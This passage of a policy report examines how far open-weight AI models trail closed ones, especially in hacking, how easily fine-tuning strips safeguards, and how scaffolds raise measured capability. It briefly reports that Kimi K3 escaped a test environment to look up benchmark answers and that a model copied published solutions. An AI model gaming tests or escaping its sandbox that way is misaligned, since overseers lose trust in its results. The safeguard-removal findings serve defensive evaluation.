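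The obvious explanation is that developers of open-weight models prepare more heavily for public tests, which Epoch also thinks makes its own estimates too short. Some of the difference may also come from the testing itself. To keep private questions private, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where faulty setups can lower their scores. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have helped closed models. The study used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to make most of the initial decisions about which results to include, although the researchers overruled some.

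The private figures are probably still more relevant to safety, because an attacker's task is unlikely to resemble a published test question. An analyst who needs a single estimate of the lag in general capability could start with six months, Epoch's stricter figure, and also try three and ten months.

### The lag in hacking

Access limits usually target particular dangerous skills, and the lag in those skills may differ from the lag in general capability. Hacking is the best-measured example. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks, of which 18 suit people with little security knowledge and 8 require an expert. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

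| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag | Cost per task, open-weight and closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | $6.12 and $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | $0.28 and $12.50 |

The costs cover only the tasks that both models solved every time. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts GLM-5.2's lag more precisely at 4.3 months.

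AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. Breaking through it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier for hacking. A full attempt cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek.

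AISI estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, the better of the two open-weight models. Its internal tests of models released from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag seems to have narrowed, but the new estimate is based on very few models, and AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

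The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to be released. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. The American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

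On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The average can understate the danger, since an attacker who can try ten times may need to succeed only once. The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The institutes didn't convert these results into months. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, which makes its poor results at writing exploits more striking. Anyone who used the general lag to set a limit on access to hacking capabilities could have underestimated how long the limit would last.

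GLM-5.3, released in August, did better. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's hacking index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 and seem to count back from that date. If so, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of late March to late April and was roughly four or five months behind when it was released. This fits Anthropic's account, which deserves some caution because Anthropic sells competing closed models. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had found for an openly available model, though still behind the leaders.

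A model can do damage without matching the frontier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A limit meant to prevent such attacks fails once an open-weight model can carry them out, even if closed models have become far more capable by then.

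### Jumps, hidden models and weak tests

A sudden jump in closed models' abilities can make the lag look shorter than it turns out to be. AISI's July comparison matched open-weight models with closed ones from February and earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results couldn't be used to predict when open-weight models would match them. If open-weight models didn't match Mythos Preview until the following January, the lag would be nine months, but estimates made before then couldn't include it.

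The estimates also omit models that companies haven't released publicly. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, and Epoch needs enough public test results to score a model. If a company finishes a model in August and releases it in December, and an open-weight model matches it in March, the published lag is three months, even though the company limited access for seven. Anthropic's unreleased models could produce such a difference.

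Weak testing can make the lag look longer than it is. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't use special techniques to improve their results. An attacker with the weights could also fine-tune the model for hacking, while testers normally use it as released. Raising the token limit didn't help the open-weight models catch up, at least on short tasks. When AISI raised it to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

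### What could change the lag

The United States and its allies restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, where many of the best open-weight models come from. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese developers have still kept up reasonably well. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than xAI's Grok 4, released six and a half months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about 1% as much training compute as Grok 4. Its compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, though, and xAI probably used more compute than it needed.

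Tighter controls could still lengthen the lag. If a developer has 1/k of the compute it would have had, better methods make up the difference after ln(k)/ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Halving the developer's compute adds about 3.6 months if g is ten and 7.6 months if g is three, which would extend a four-month lag to about 8 or 12 months. This assumes that compute limits the developer, but a company with fewer chips can protect its most important training run by cutting other work.

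Distillation shortens the lag by letting followers copy skills from stronger models instead of developing those skills themselves. The Decoder suggests it may also explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind in hacking. One possible reason is that closed models often refuse to write exploits, so their answers contain few good examples to train on. Closed developers could lengthen the lag by detecting customers who collect answers for training, or by giving fewer people access to their best models.

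Closed developers may also gain an advantage from user feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects them to train models directly on it, which is harder for a company whose customers run downloaded copies on their own machines. It treats the future of the gap as mainly an economic question, because companies need revenue to pay for the next model.

The lag may depend most on whether developers keep publishing weights. Meta and Alibaba released many of the earlier leading open-weight models, but Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from the spring of 2026, as available only through the companies' own services. Raschka's figures give a rough idea of what would happen if Chinese developers stopped publishing. The best American open-weight model on December 3, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so without the Chinese models the lag would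 have been six months instead of three. A single company could shorten it again by publishing the weights of a better model. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

A developer can also weaken a particular skill before publishing a model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but Kimi K3 had scored only 33%. Even with the cut, the new release brought open-weight models much closer to the frontier on that test.

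### Running the weights

Weights are only useful to someone with enough hardware to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). If they are compressed to half a byte each, as is common for large models, they fill 1.4 terabytes. That requires at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips, or in practice three servers with eight chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, the servers cost $48 an hour to rent. An amateur with $1,000, the lowest budget on RAND's scale, could run the model for about 20 hours.

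Hardware adds little delay for people willing to rent it, but more for those who want to use their own computer, perhaps to avoid leaving records with a rental company. A good gaming graphics card has about 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed model with around 35 billion weights. Nobody seems to have measured this extra delay systematically, but Epoch's table allows a rough estimate. An open-weight Alibaba model with 235 billion weights passed 145 on the capabilities index in July 2025, about three months after OpenAI released o3, which scored 147. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model with 35 billion weights, reached about the same score seven months later, in February 2026.

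On that comparison, requiring a model to run on ordinary hardware adds about seven months to the delay, for a total of ten months after o3. The real delay could be longer, because the smaller model's score could be off by several points and Alibaba's hosted version may perform better than a compressed copy on a home computer.

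## Checking which safeguards survive the release of weights

Most safeguards that AI companies rely on, such as filters, monitoring and bans, are part of the service around a model. They don't apply to a copy running on someone else's computer, and the developer can't withdraw that copy if the model turns out to be faulty.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face.

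Other safeguards are part of the weights, so every copy starts with them. Refusal training is one, but anyone able to fine-tune a model can reverse it cheaply. Leaving a subject out of the training data should be a longer-lasting safeguard, because an attacker has to find the material and train the model on it.

| Safeguard | Where it lives | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, filters, customer screening, bans | Developer's service | Ends at once |
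| Withdrawal of a faulty model | Developer's service | Slows new downloads but leaves existing copies |
| Refusal training | Weights | Stays until someone reverses it, at little cost |
| Tamper-resistant training | Weights | Stays, and may cost somewhat more to reverse |
| Missing knowledge | Gaps in what the weights contain | Stays until someone supplies the knowledge |

A predictor's lack of goals would also live in its weights, so further training might change that too.

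Comparisons of open and closed models also depend on where the safeguards are. In the British and American tests of Kimi K3, the closed American models were much better at writing exploits. But TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the testers had switched off the closed models' service-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits. If a stronger model refuses to write exploits, a weaker one that will write them may be more useful to an attacker.

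### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported that it could withstand up to 5,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.

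Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) soon undermined this claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They ran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. Before the attacks, the protected model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, the same as guessing. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded, raising the score to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the model's score before TAR was applied.

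Repeated runs matter because an attacker can keep the best result. If an attack works 30% of the time, a tester who tries it once will usually report that the defence held. An attacker who tries it five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of at least one success.

TAR had also damaged the model. Its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 74% to 5%, and it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. It also complied more often with other kinds of harmful request, with the rate on one test rising from 4% to 19%.

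Casper and colleagues also found the same gap between developers' results and other people's. Developers often report that such defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but when a different team tests them, the best last only several hundred training steps.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine types of attack, searching for the most effective settings each time. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that has lost its knowledge is of little use to an attacker. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model's answers scored at least 0.74 under its most effective attack. Five of the models had defences against tampering. One defence, TAR, lowered the harmfulness score under the most effective attack by 0.12, but the model's general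 knowledge score had already dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

They then applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full attacks while keeping the model useful. Against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, one defence did much better after tuning, cutting one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. The weak attack is closer to what might happen when a business fine-tunes a model on its own records without checking them carefully. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be worth having against accidents, even though it adds little protection against someone trying to remove the safeguards.

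*TamperBench* mostly tested models with 8 billion weights or fewer, though two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to tamper with. It covered defences that make a model refuse harmful requests, but not those that keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the most thorough public test of withholding dangerous knowledge from a model as a safeguard. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each. They trained one on the full dataset and others on a version without documents that might help someone make a biological weapon.

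Their filter has two stages. A keyword list first flags any document with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of all documents. A small language model then checks the flagged documents and restores the harmless ones, using less than 1% of the compute needed for training. The strictest version skips the second stage and discards every flagged document.

The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself very dangerous. Many of the original questions were too easy to game, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran another version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common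 sense and reading.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the material removed from their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those other methods but did not teach the filtered models the removed material.

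Ten thousand steps is still not much training. Each attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the model's original training and took about 17 hours on two chips. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, puts the cost at around $200, so an amateur with $1,000 could afford several attempts. Each step costs more on a larger model, but according to the essay, nobody has measured how the number of steps changes with model size.

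Good data may be harder to get than computing power. The test questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used cost their makers over $200,000, and those were chosen to be fairly harmless. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find real expertise. As a hypothetical example, suppose restoring the knowledge costs $50,000 and this cost halves every year. By the working-life formula, the filter would hold for ln(50)/ln(2), or 5.6 years, against an amateur with $1,000, and for 2.3 years against a professional with $10,000. It would not hold at all against a criminal syndicate with $1 million.

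Even those figures assume that every attacker has to restore the model themselves. If one attacker publishes the restored model, everyone else can download it. Attackers can also switch to another developer's model. Since open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, an equally capable model without the filter could be released long before 5.6 years have passed.

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models then did well. They failed again when the researchers added circuit breaking, a second defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. But no combination of defences withstood attacks that also included fine-tuning.

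How serious this is depends on what the document contains. Someone who already has a complete set of instructions gains little from a model that can repeat them. The model is more dangerous if it can search for scattered papers, judge which ones are right and combine them. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search better than novices, so a model that lacks knowledge of the subject may also search badly, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

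Filtering training data seems to suit some dangers better than others. It has worked for specialised scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but much less well for toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests, neither of which requires precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biology to the training data, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

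The models tested were small and too briefly trained to compete even with other open models of the same size, and multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for laboratory work. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the remaining training text. The study is the best evidence for a lasting safeguard in open weights, but it covers only one subject and one size of model.

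### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can also estimate how dangerous the model would be if every safeguard failed. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker by using OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train an equally good model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the resulting models.

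In biology, the strengthened model scored lower than OpenAI's o3 on three of four internal tests and one point higher on the fourth. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI and got similar scores for the strengthened model and o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High in either biology or hacking.

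OpenAI also asked whether the release would advance what open models can do. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI had not strengthened the other open models in the same way, so its comparison probably underestimates them and overstates how much gpt-oss adds.

This comparison could still mislead if every developer relied on it. Five releases in a row that each score 4 points higher than the last add 20 points in total, even though no single release adds much. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's High level prevents this if the developer treats reaching it as a reason not to publish.

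A worst-case test also becomes outdated, because the weights stay public while fine-tuning methods and tools improve. An attacker in 2028 can use 2028 methods on a model that OpenAI tested with 2025 methods. A model that barely passes should probably not be released, and the wider the margin, the longer the result will remain useful.

The tests also checked OpenAI's own data filtering, which had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, suggesting that the filtering had little effect. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Halving the text on a subject still leaves a model plenty to learn from, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of it and discarded a lot of harmless text in the process.

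Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) adds that Meta generally publishes no figures for dangerous capabilities when it evaluates its Llama models.

### Moonshot's cut to hacking skill

Moonshot is a rare example of a developer that has published how removing hacking material affected a leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The removal lowered the model's score on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of tasks it couldn't solve. The released model still kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

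The effect may have been small partly because of when Moonshot made the cut. Maier describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. If so, the removal affected only the additional training, and whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking stayed in the weights. Hacking is also hard to separate from useful work. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and a model that can find and repair a flaw in a program already has much of the skill needed to exploit one. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem for filtering.

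Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and by its own figures it succeeded. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Without the cut, K3.1 Pro would have set a new high for open models.

The same figure shows how little the cut restricts attackers. They don't need to restore K3.1 Pro's missing skill if they can download DeepSeek's model instead, so the cut was ineffective as a restriction on hacking from the start. It could become more useful if other developers made similar cuts, because attackers would then have no better model to switch to.

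### Judging a claim of durability

A claim that a safeguard is "tamper-resistant" means little unless it specifies the attacker's resources. Qi and colleagues draw a comparison with safe ratings. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent rating for a model would specify the attacker's computing power, data and expertise, and which methods were allowed. A regulator could then estimate the cost of the attack and compare it with the budgets of the people it worries about.

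The number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands is a poor measure of its durability. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can often get around its safeguards more cheaply without retraining it, so a test limited to fine-tuning can exaggerate durability.

Several teams should test each defence, including some that didn't develop it. The 10,000 steps reported in *Deep Ignorance* come from its own team's tests, while the several hundred that other defences survived come from tests by outsiders, so comparing the two figures overstates filtering's advantage. The tenfold advantage is more reliable because the team attacked the other defences in the same way. The team also published its models, so others can try stronger attacks.

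Each team should repeat its attacks and report the worst result as well as the average. It should also check that the protected model still does ordinary work well, preferably using tests that the defence's developer didn't choose. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, measures safety and general ability throughout an attack rather than only before and after it. This can reveal a point during the attack when the safeguard has failed but the model is still fully useful. A final measurement could miss that point if the attack later damaged the model.

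Even a careful test can't show how often real attackers will succeed. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, identifies a key gap in the evidence on how well these safeguards work in practice.

### What open weights are good for

Open weights help researchers as well as attackers, and nearly all the research in this section depended on them. Qi and colleagues could show that TAR was weaker than claimed because its developers had published the protected model. A company that makes similar claims about a closed model can decide who gets to check them, and how closely.

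Researchers can also look inside an open model, change it and repeat one another's experiments without asking permission. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent safety researchers study a model close to the frontier that few of them could have afforded to train.

Open weights also benefit ordinary users. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. A business that relies on one doesn't have to worry that the developer will raise its prices, change the model or shut it down. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were out, other companies could host the model.

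Developers can provide some of these benefits without publishing weights, for example by giving selected researchers deeper access to a closed model. This access helps with scrutiny, but the developer still chooses the researchers, and users who want privacy or independence gain nothing from it. The benefits of open weights are considerable, and for most models they probably outweigh the risks. That balance changes when a model could help a novice cause mass casualties, because the possible harm grows much more than the benefits do.

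Good filtering would avoid part of this choice, since a hospital rarely needs a model with knowledge of how to make a virus spread more easily, though a vaccine laboratory might. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers who want credit for openness should treat this kind of safety work as part of the job.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model in stages. It can give the model to a small group of testers, then offer it through its own service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Until it publishes the weights, which can't be undone, the developer can still add a filter, retrain the model or cancel the release.

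Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment, which found that the model could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company network and that its safeguards didn't prevent it from trying. The ten days between the announcement and the planned release allowed time for this testing, but hardly enough to retrain a model of that size. Moonshot went on to publish the weights.

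Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The developer could have restricted a closed model while investigating, but Kimi K3's weights were already public, so anyone could have a copy.

A longer hosted stage would give outside testers more time and let the developer see how people misuse the model. But it might not reveal the most serious misuse, because someone planning a crime has little reason to use a monitored service if the weights will be public in ten days. Testers have to look for that kind of misuse themselves, which is another reason to combine staged release with worst-case tests.

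Developers can share part of a model without giving up control, but no method is ready for the largest models. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, so that nobody else can run the whole model. This slows the model down, and in experiments on small models attackers have easily reconstructed the missing part. A developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form and keep the ability to prepare inputs for them. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems of this kind can handle only tens of millions of weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

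For now, staged release mostly means waiting and testing. To get much out of it, a developer should decide beforehand which results would stop the release, and leave enough time to act on them. Waiting delays the benefits to users and may let a competitor publish first. But waiting too long is easier to correct than publishing too early, because a developer can't take the weights back.

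## Measuring what agent scaffolding adds to a model

A published model can become more capable without further training if people write a better scaffold around it or pay for longer attempts. Customers of a closed model can do the same, within the limits its developer sets. None of this adds to a model's training compute, so a compute threshold doesn't reflect it.

### One task through the loop

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, present 642 ordinary software tasks for testing AI agents. One involves a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When the program can't read an application's name, it should use the folder's name without the ending, so that "Sample.app" becomes "Sample". An agent might do the task like this:

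1. The scaffold sends the model its standing instructions, the task and a list of tools, such as a command line and a file editor.
2. The model outputs a request to search the files for the code that reads application names.
3. The scaffold runs the search and calls the model again, with the result added to the text.
4. The model outputs an edit, which the scaffold makes.
5. The model requests a test run. The test prints "Sample.app", so the model outputs a correction on the next call.
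6. The loop stops when the model outputs that it has finished, or when it runs out of time or tokens.

The model retains nothing between calls. It has only the text that the scaffold sends each time, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. On a long task, this text becomes too long for the model to process at once, so the scaffold has to shorten it, often by replacing the older parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out the rule about ".app", the model may repeat its mistake.

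Some scaffolds run several copies of a model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares a simple loop called ReAct, which works much like the steps above, with a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. It then carries out the top-rated action.

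A scaffold can also be tiny. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold is about 100 lines of code, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), and its only tool is a command line. Bengio and colleagues describe using the same kind of loop to turn a goal-free predictor into an agent.

### The same weights, a higher score

A capability test measures a model together with one scaffold and one budget, on one date. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, an older set of 500 software tasks. A team submitted results for the same scaffold and model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three dates. From lowest to highest, the scores were 198, 277 and 314 tasks solved. This spread is unusual, as results in four similar cases differed by only 13 to 41 tasks. But anyone who had judged the model by the lowest score would have badly underestimated it.

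### Compute-equivalent gain

To see what a better scaffold does to a compute threshold, an analyst has to convert the higher score into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain does this. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its score again with the improvement.
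3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step is the hard one, because usually nobody has trained a model of exactly the right size. Sometimes a larger model provides a lower limit on the gain. In one case, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second model, trained to spot correct answers, picked the best. Together they beat a model with 175 billion weights that had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26-fold.

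The other approach is to assume that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. If k times the compute adds D points and the improvement adds d points, the gain is k^(d/D). On another maths test, 200 times the compute added 20 points and a better way of training the answer-checker added 8 points, so the gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Davidson and colleagues applied these methods to results from other papers. Most of the improvements they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Any extra training usually took less than 1% of the original compute, but some improvements made the model far more expensive to use.

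| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
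| An agent that explores alternative attempts | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |

The last row compares GPT-3.5 in an agent scaffold with GPT-4 on its own. GPT-3.5 did better at writing short programs, although GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much compute to train. The scaffold tried 5 options at each of up to 8 steps and called the model twice per option, for a total of up to 80 calls.

This comparison works only because a model without a scaffold can also write short programs. If a task requires browsing the web or running code, a model without tools fails however much compute went into training it, so the ratio is meaningless. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agents for such tasks. The straight-line method also becomes unreliable when larger models barely score higher, and for one maths test it gave a gain of 1.2 million.

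The table is now mostly of historical interest. Today's reasoning models already work step by step, and developers train them to use tools, so an outsider can't get the same gains by adding these abilities again.

### Whether scaffolds add less now

*Coding Agents Have Converged* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench varied by 30 percentage points across nine scaffolds. The median range for models with at least two scaffolds was 15.6 points. Repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold typically differed by 5.4 points, so chance probably explains only part of the range.

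The choice of scaffold makes much less difference for newer models on similar tasks. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of SWE-bench tasks with the 100-line scaffold and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one.

METR compared scaffolds by time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines task length as the time skilled people take. METR ran Opus 4.5 in the ReAct scaffold and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, then repeatedly resampled the results. Claude Code did better in 50.7% of samples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex tool beat the Triframe scaffold in only 14.5% of samples. Claude Code and Codex are designed for programmers who check in on the work, so a test without a human user may underestimate them.

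Dan and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with three open-weight models in three scaffolds:

| Model | Share of 642 tasks solved | Solved out of the 51 hardest |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6–96.6% | 43–44 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.0–97.7% | 41–45 |
| Inkling | 84.1–91.6% | 21–32 |

Scores this close to 100% leave a better scaffold little room to help, but the two stronger models also did about equally well in every scaffold on the hardest tasks, where there was more room. Scaffolds had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another.

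Reinforcement learning is a likely reason for the smaller differences. A model trained on long tasks with tools can learn to plan and check its work without a scaffold that forces it to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports faster progress on three of four measures since reasoning models appeared. The exception was a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This pattern fits the explanation, but other things changed over the same months.

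Zhang and colleagues argue that scaffolds still matter, and that on long tasks the scaffold often affects scores more than the choice between similarly capable models. Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, while six leading models in the standard scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other. Automated improvements to a scaffold also raised GPT-5.4's score on command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%.

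Some of the 9.5-point gain for Opus 4.5 may come from faults in the test. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the original benchmark's 731 tasks. They also report that a leading model copied published solutions from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the testers blocked access to the site hosting the solutions, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. The GPT-5.4 result is harder to dismiss, and suggests that a determined programmer can still get several extra points from a recent model.

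Scaffolds can have larger effects outside software. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on questions that require web searches and reading files. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 points, or by 14 if runs that crashed count as failures. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but Opus gained more on these questions than Anthropic's smaller models. However, the models' reasoning modes were off and the simplest scaffold had a different web tool, so the test probably exaggerates how much scaffolds matter in normal use.

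A scaffold that works well for one model can also handicap another. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored 100% in the benchmark's own scaffold, while GPT-5.4 scored about 44 points lower there than in Codex. An evaluator who used only the benchmark's scaffold would have seriously underestimated GPT-5.4.

Scaffolds seem to add less than they did in 2024, at least for strong models on software tasks. Most of the remaining risk for an evaluator is in choosing a bad scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. A regulator worried about one skill should therefore test that skill in several scaffolds.

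### Longer and repeated attempts

Using more compute when running a model can still make a large difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt improved performance on software tasks by about 25%.

Testers often allow that many tokens already. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models in one simple scaffold with token budgets above the usual limits. The last column of the table shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

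| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
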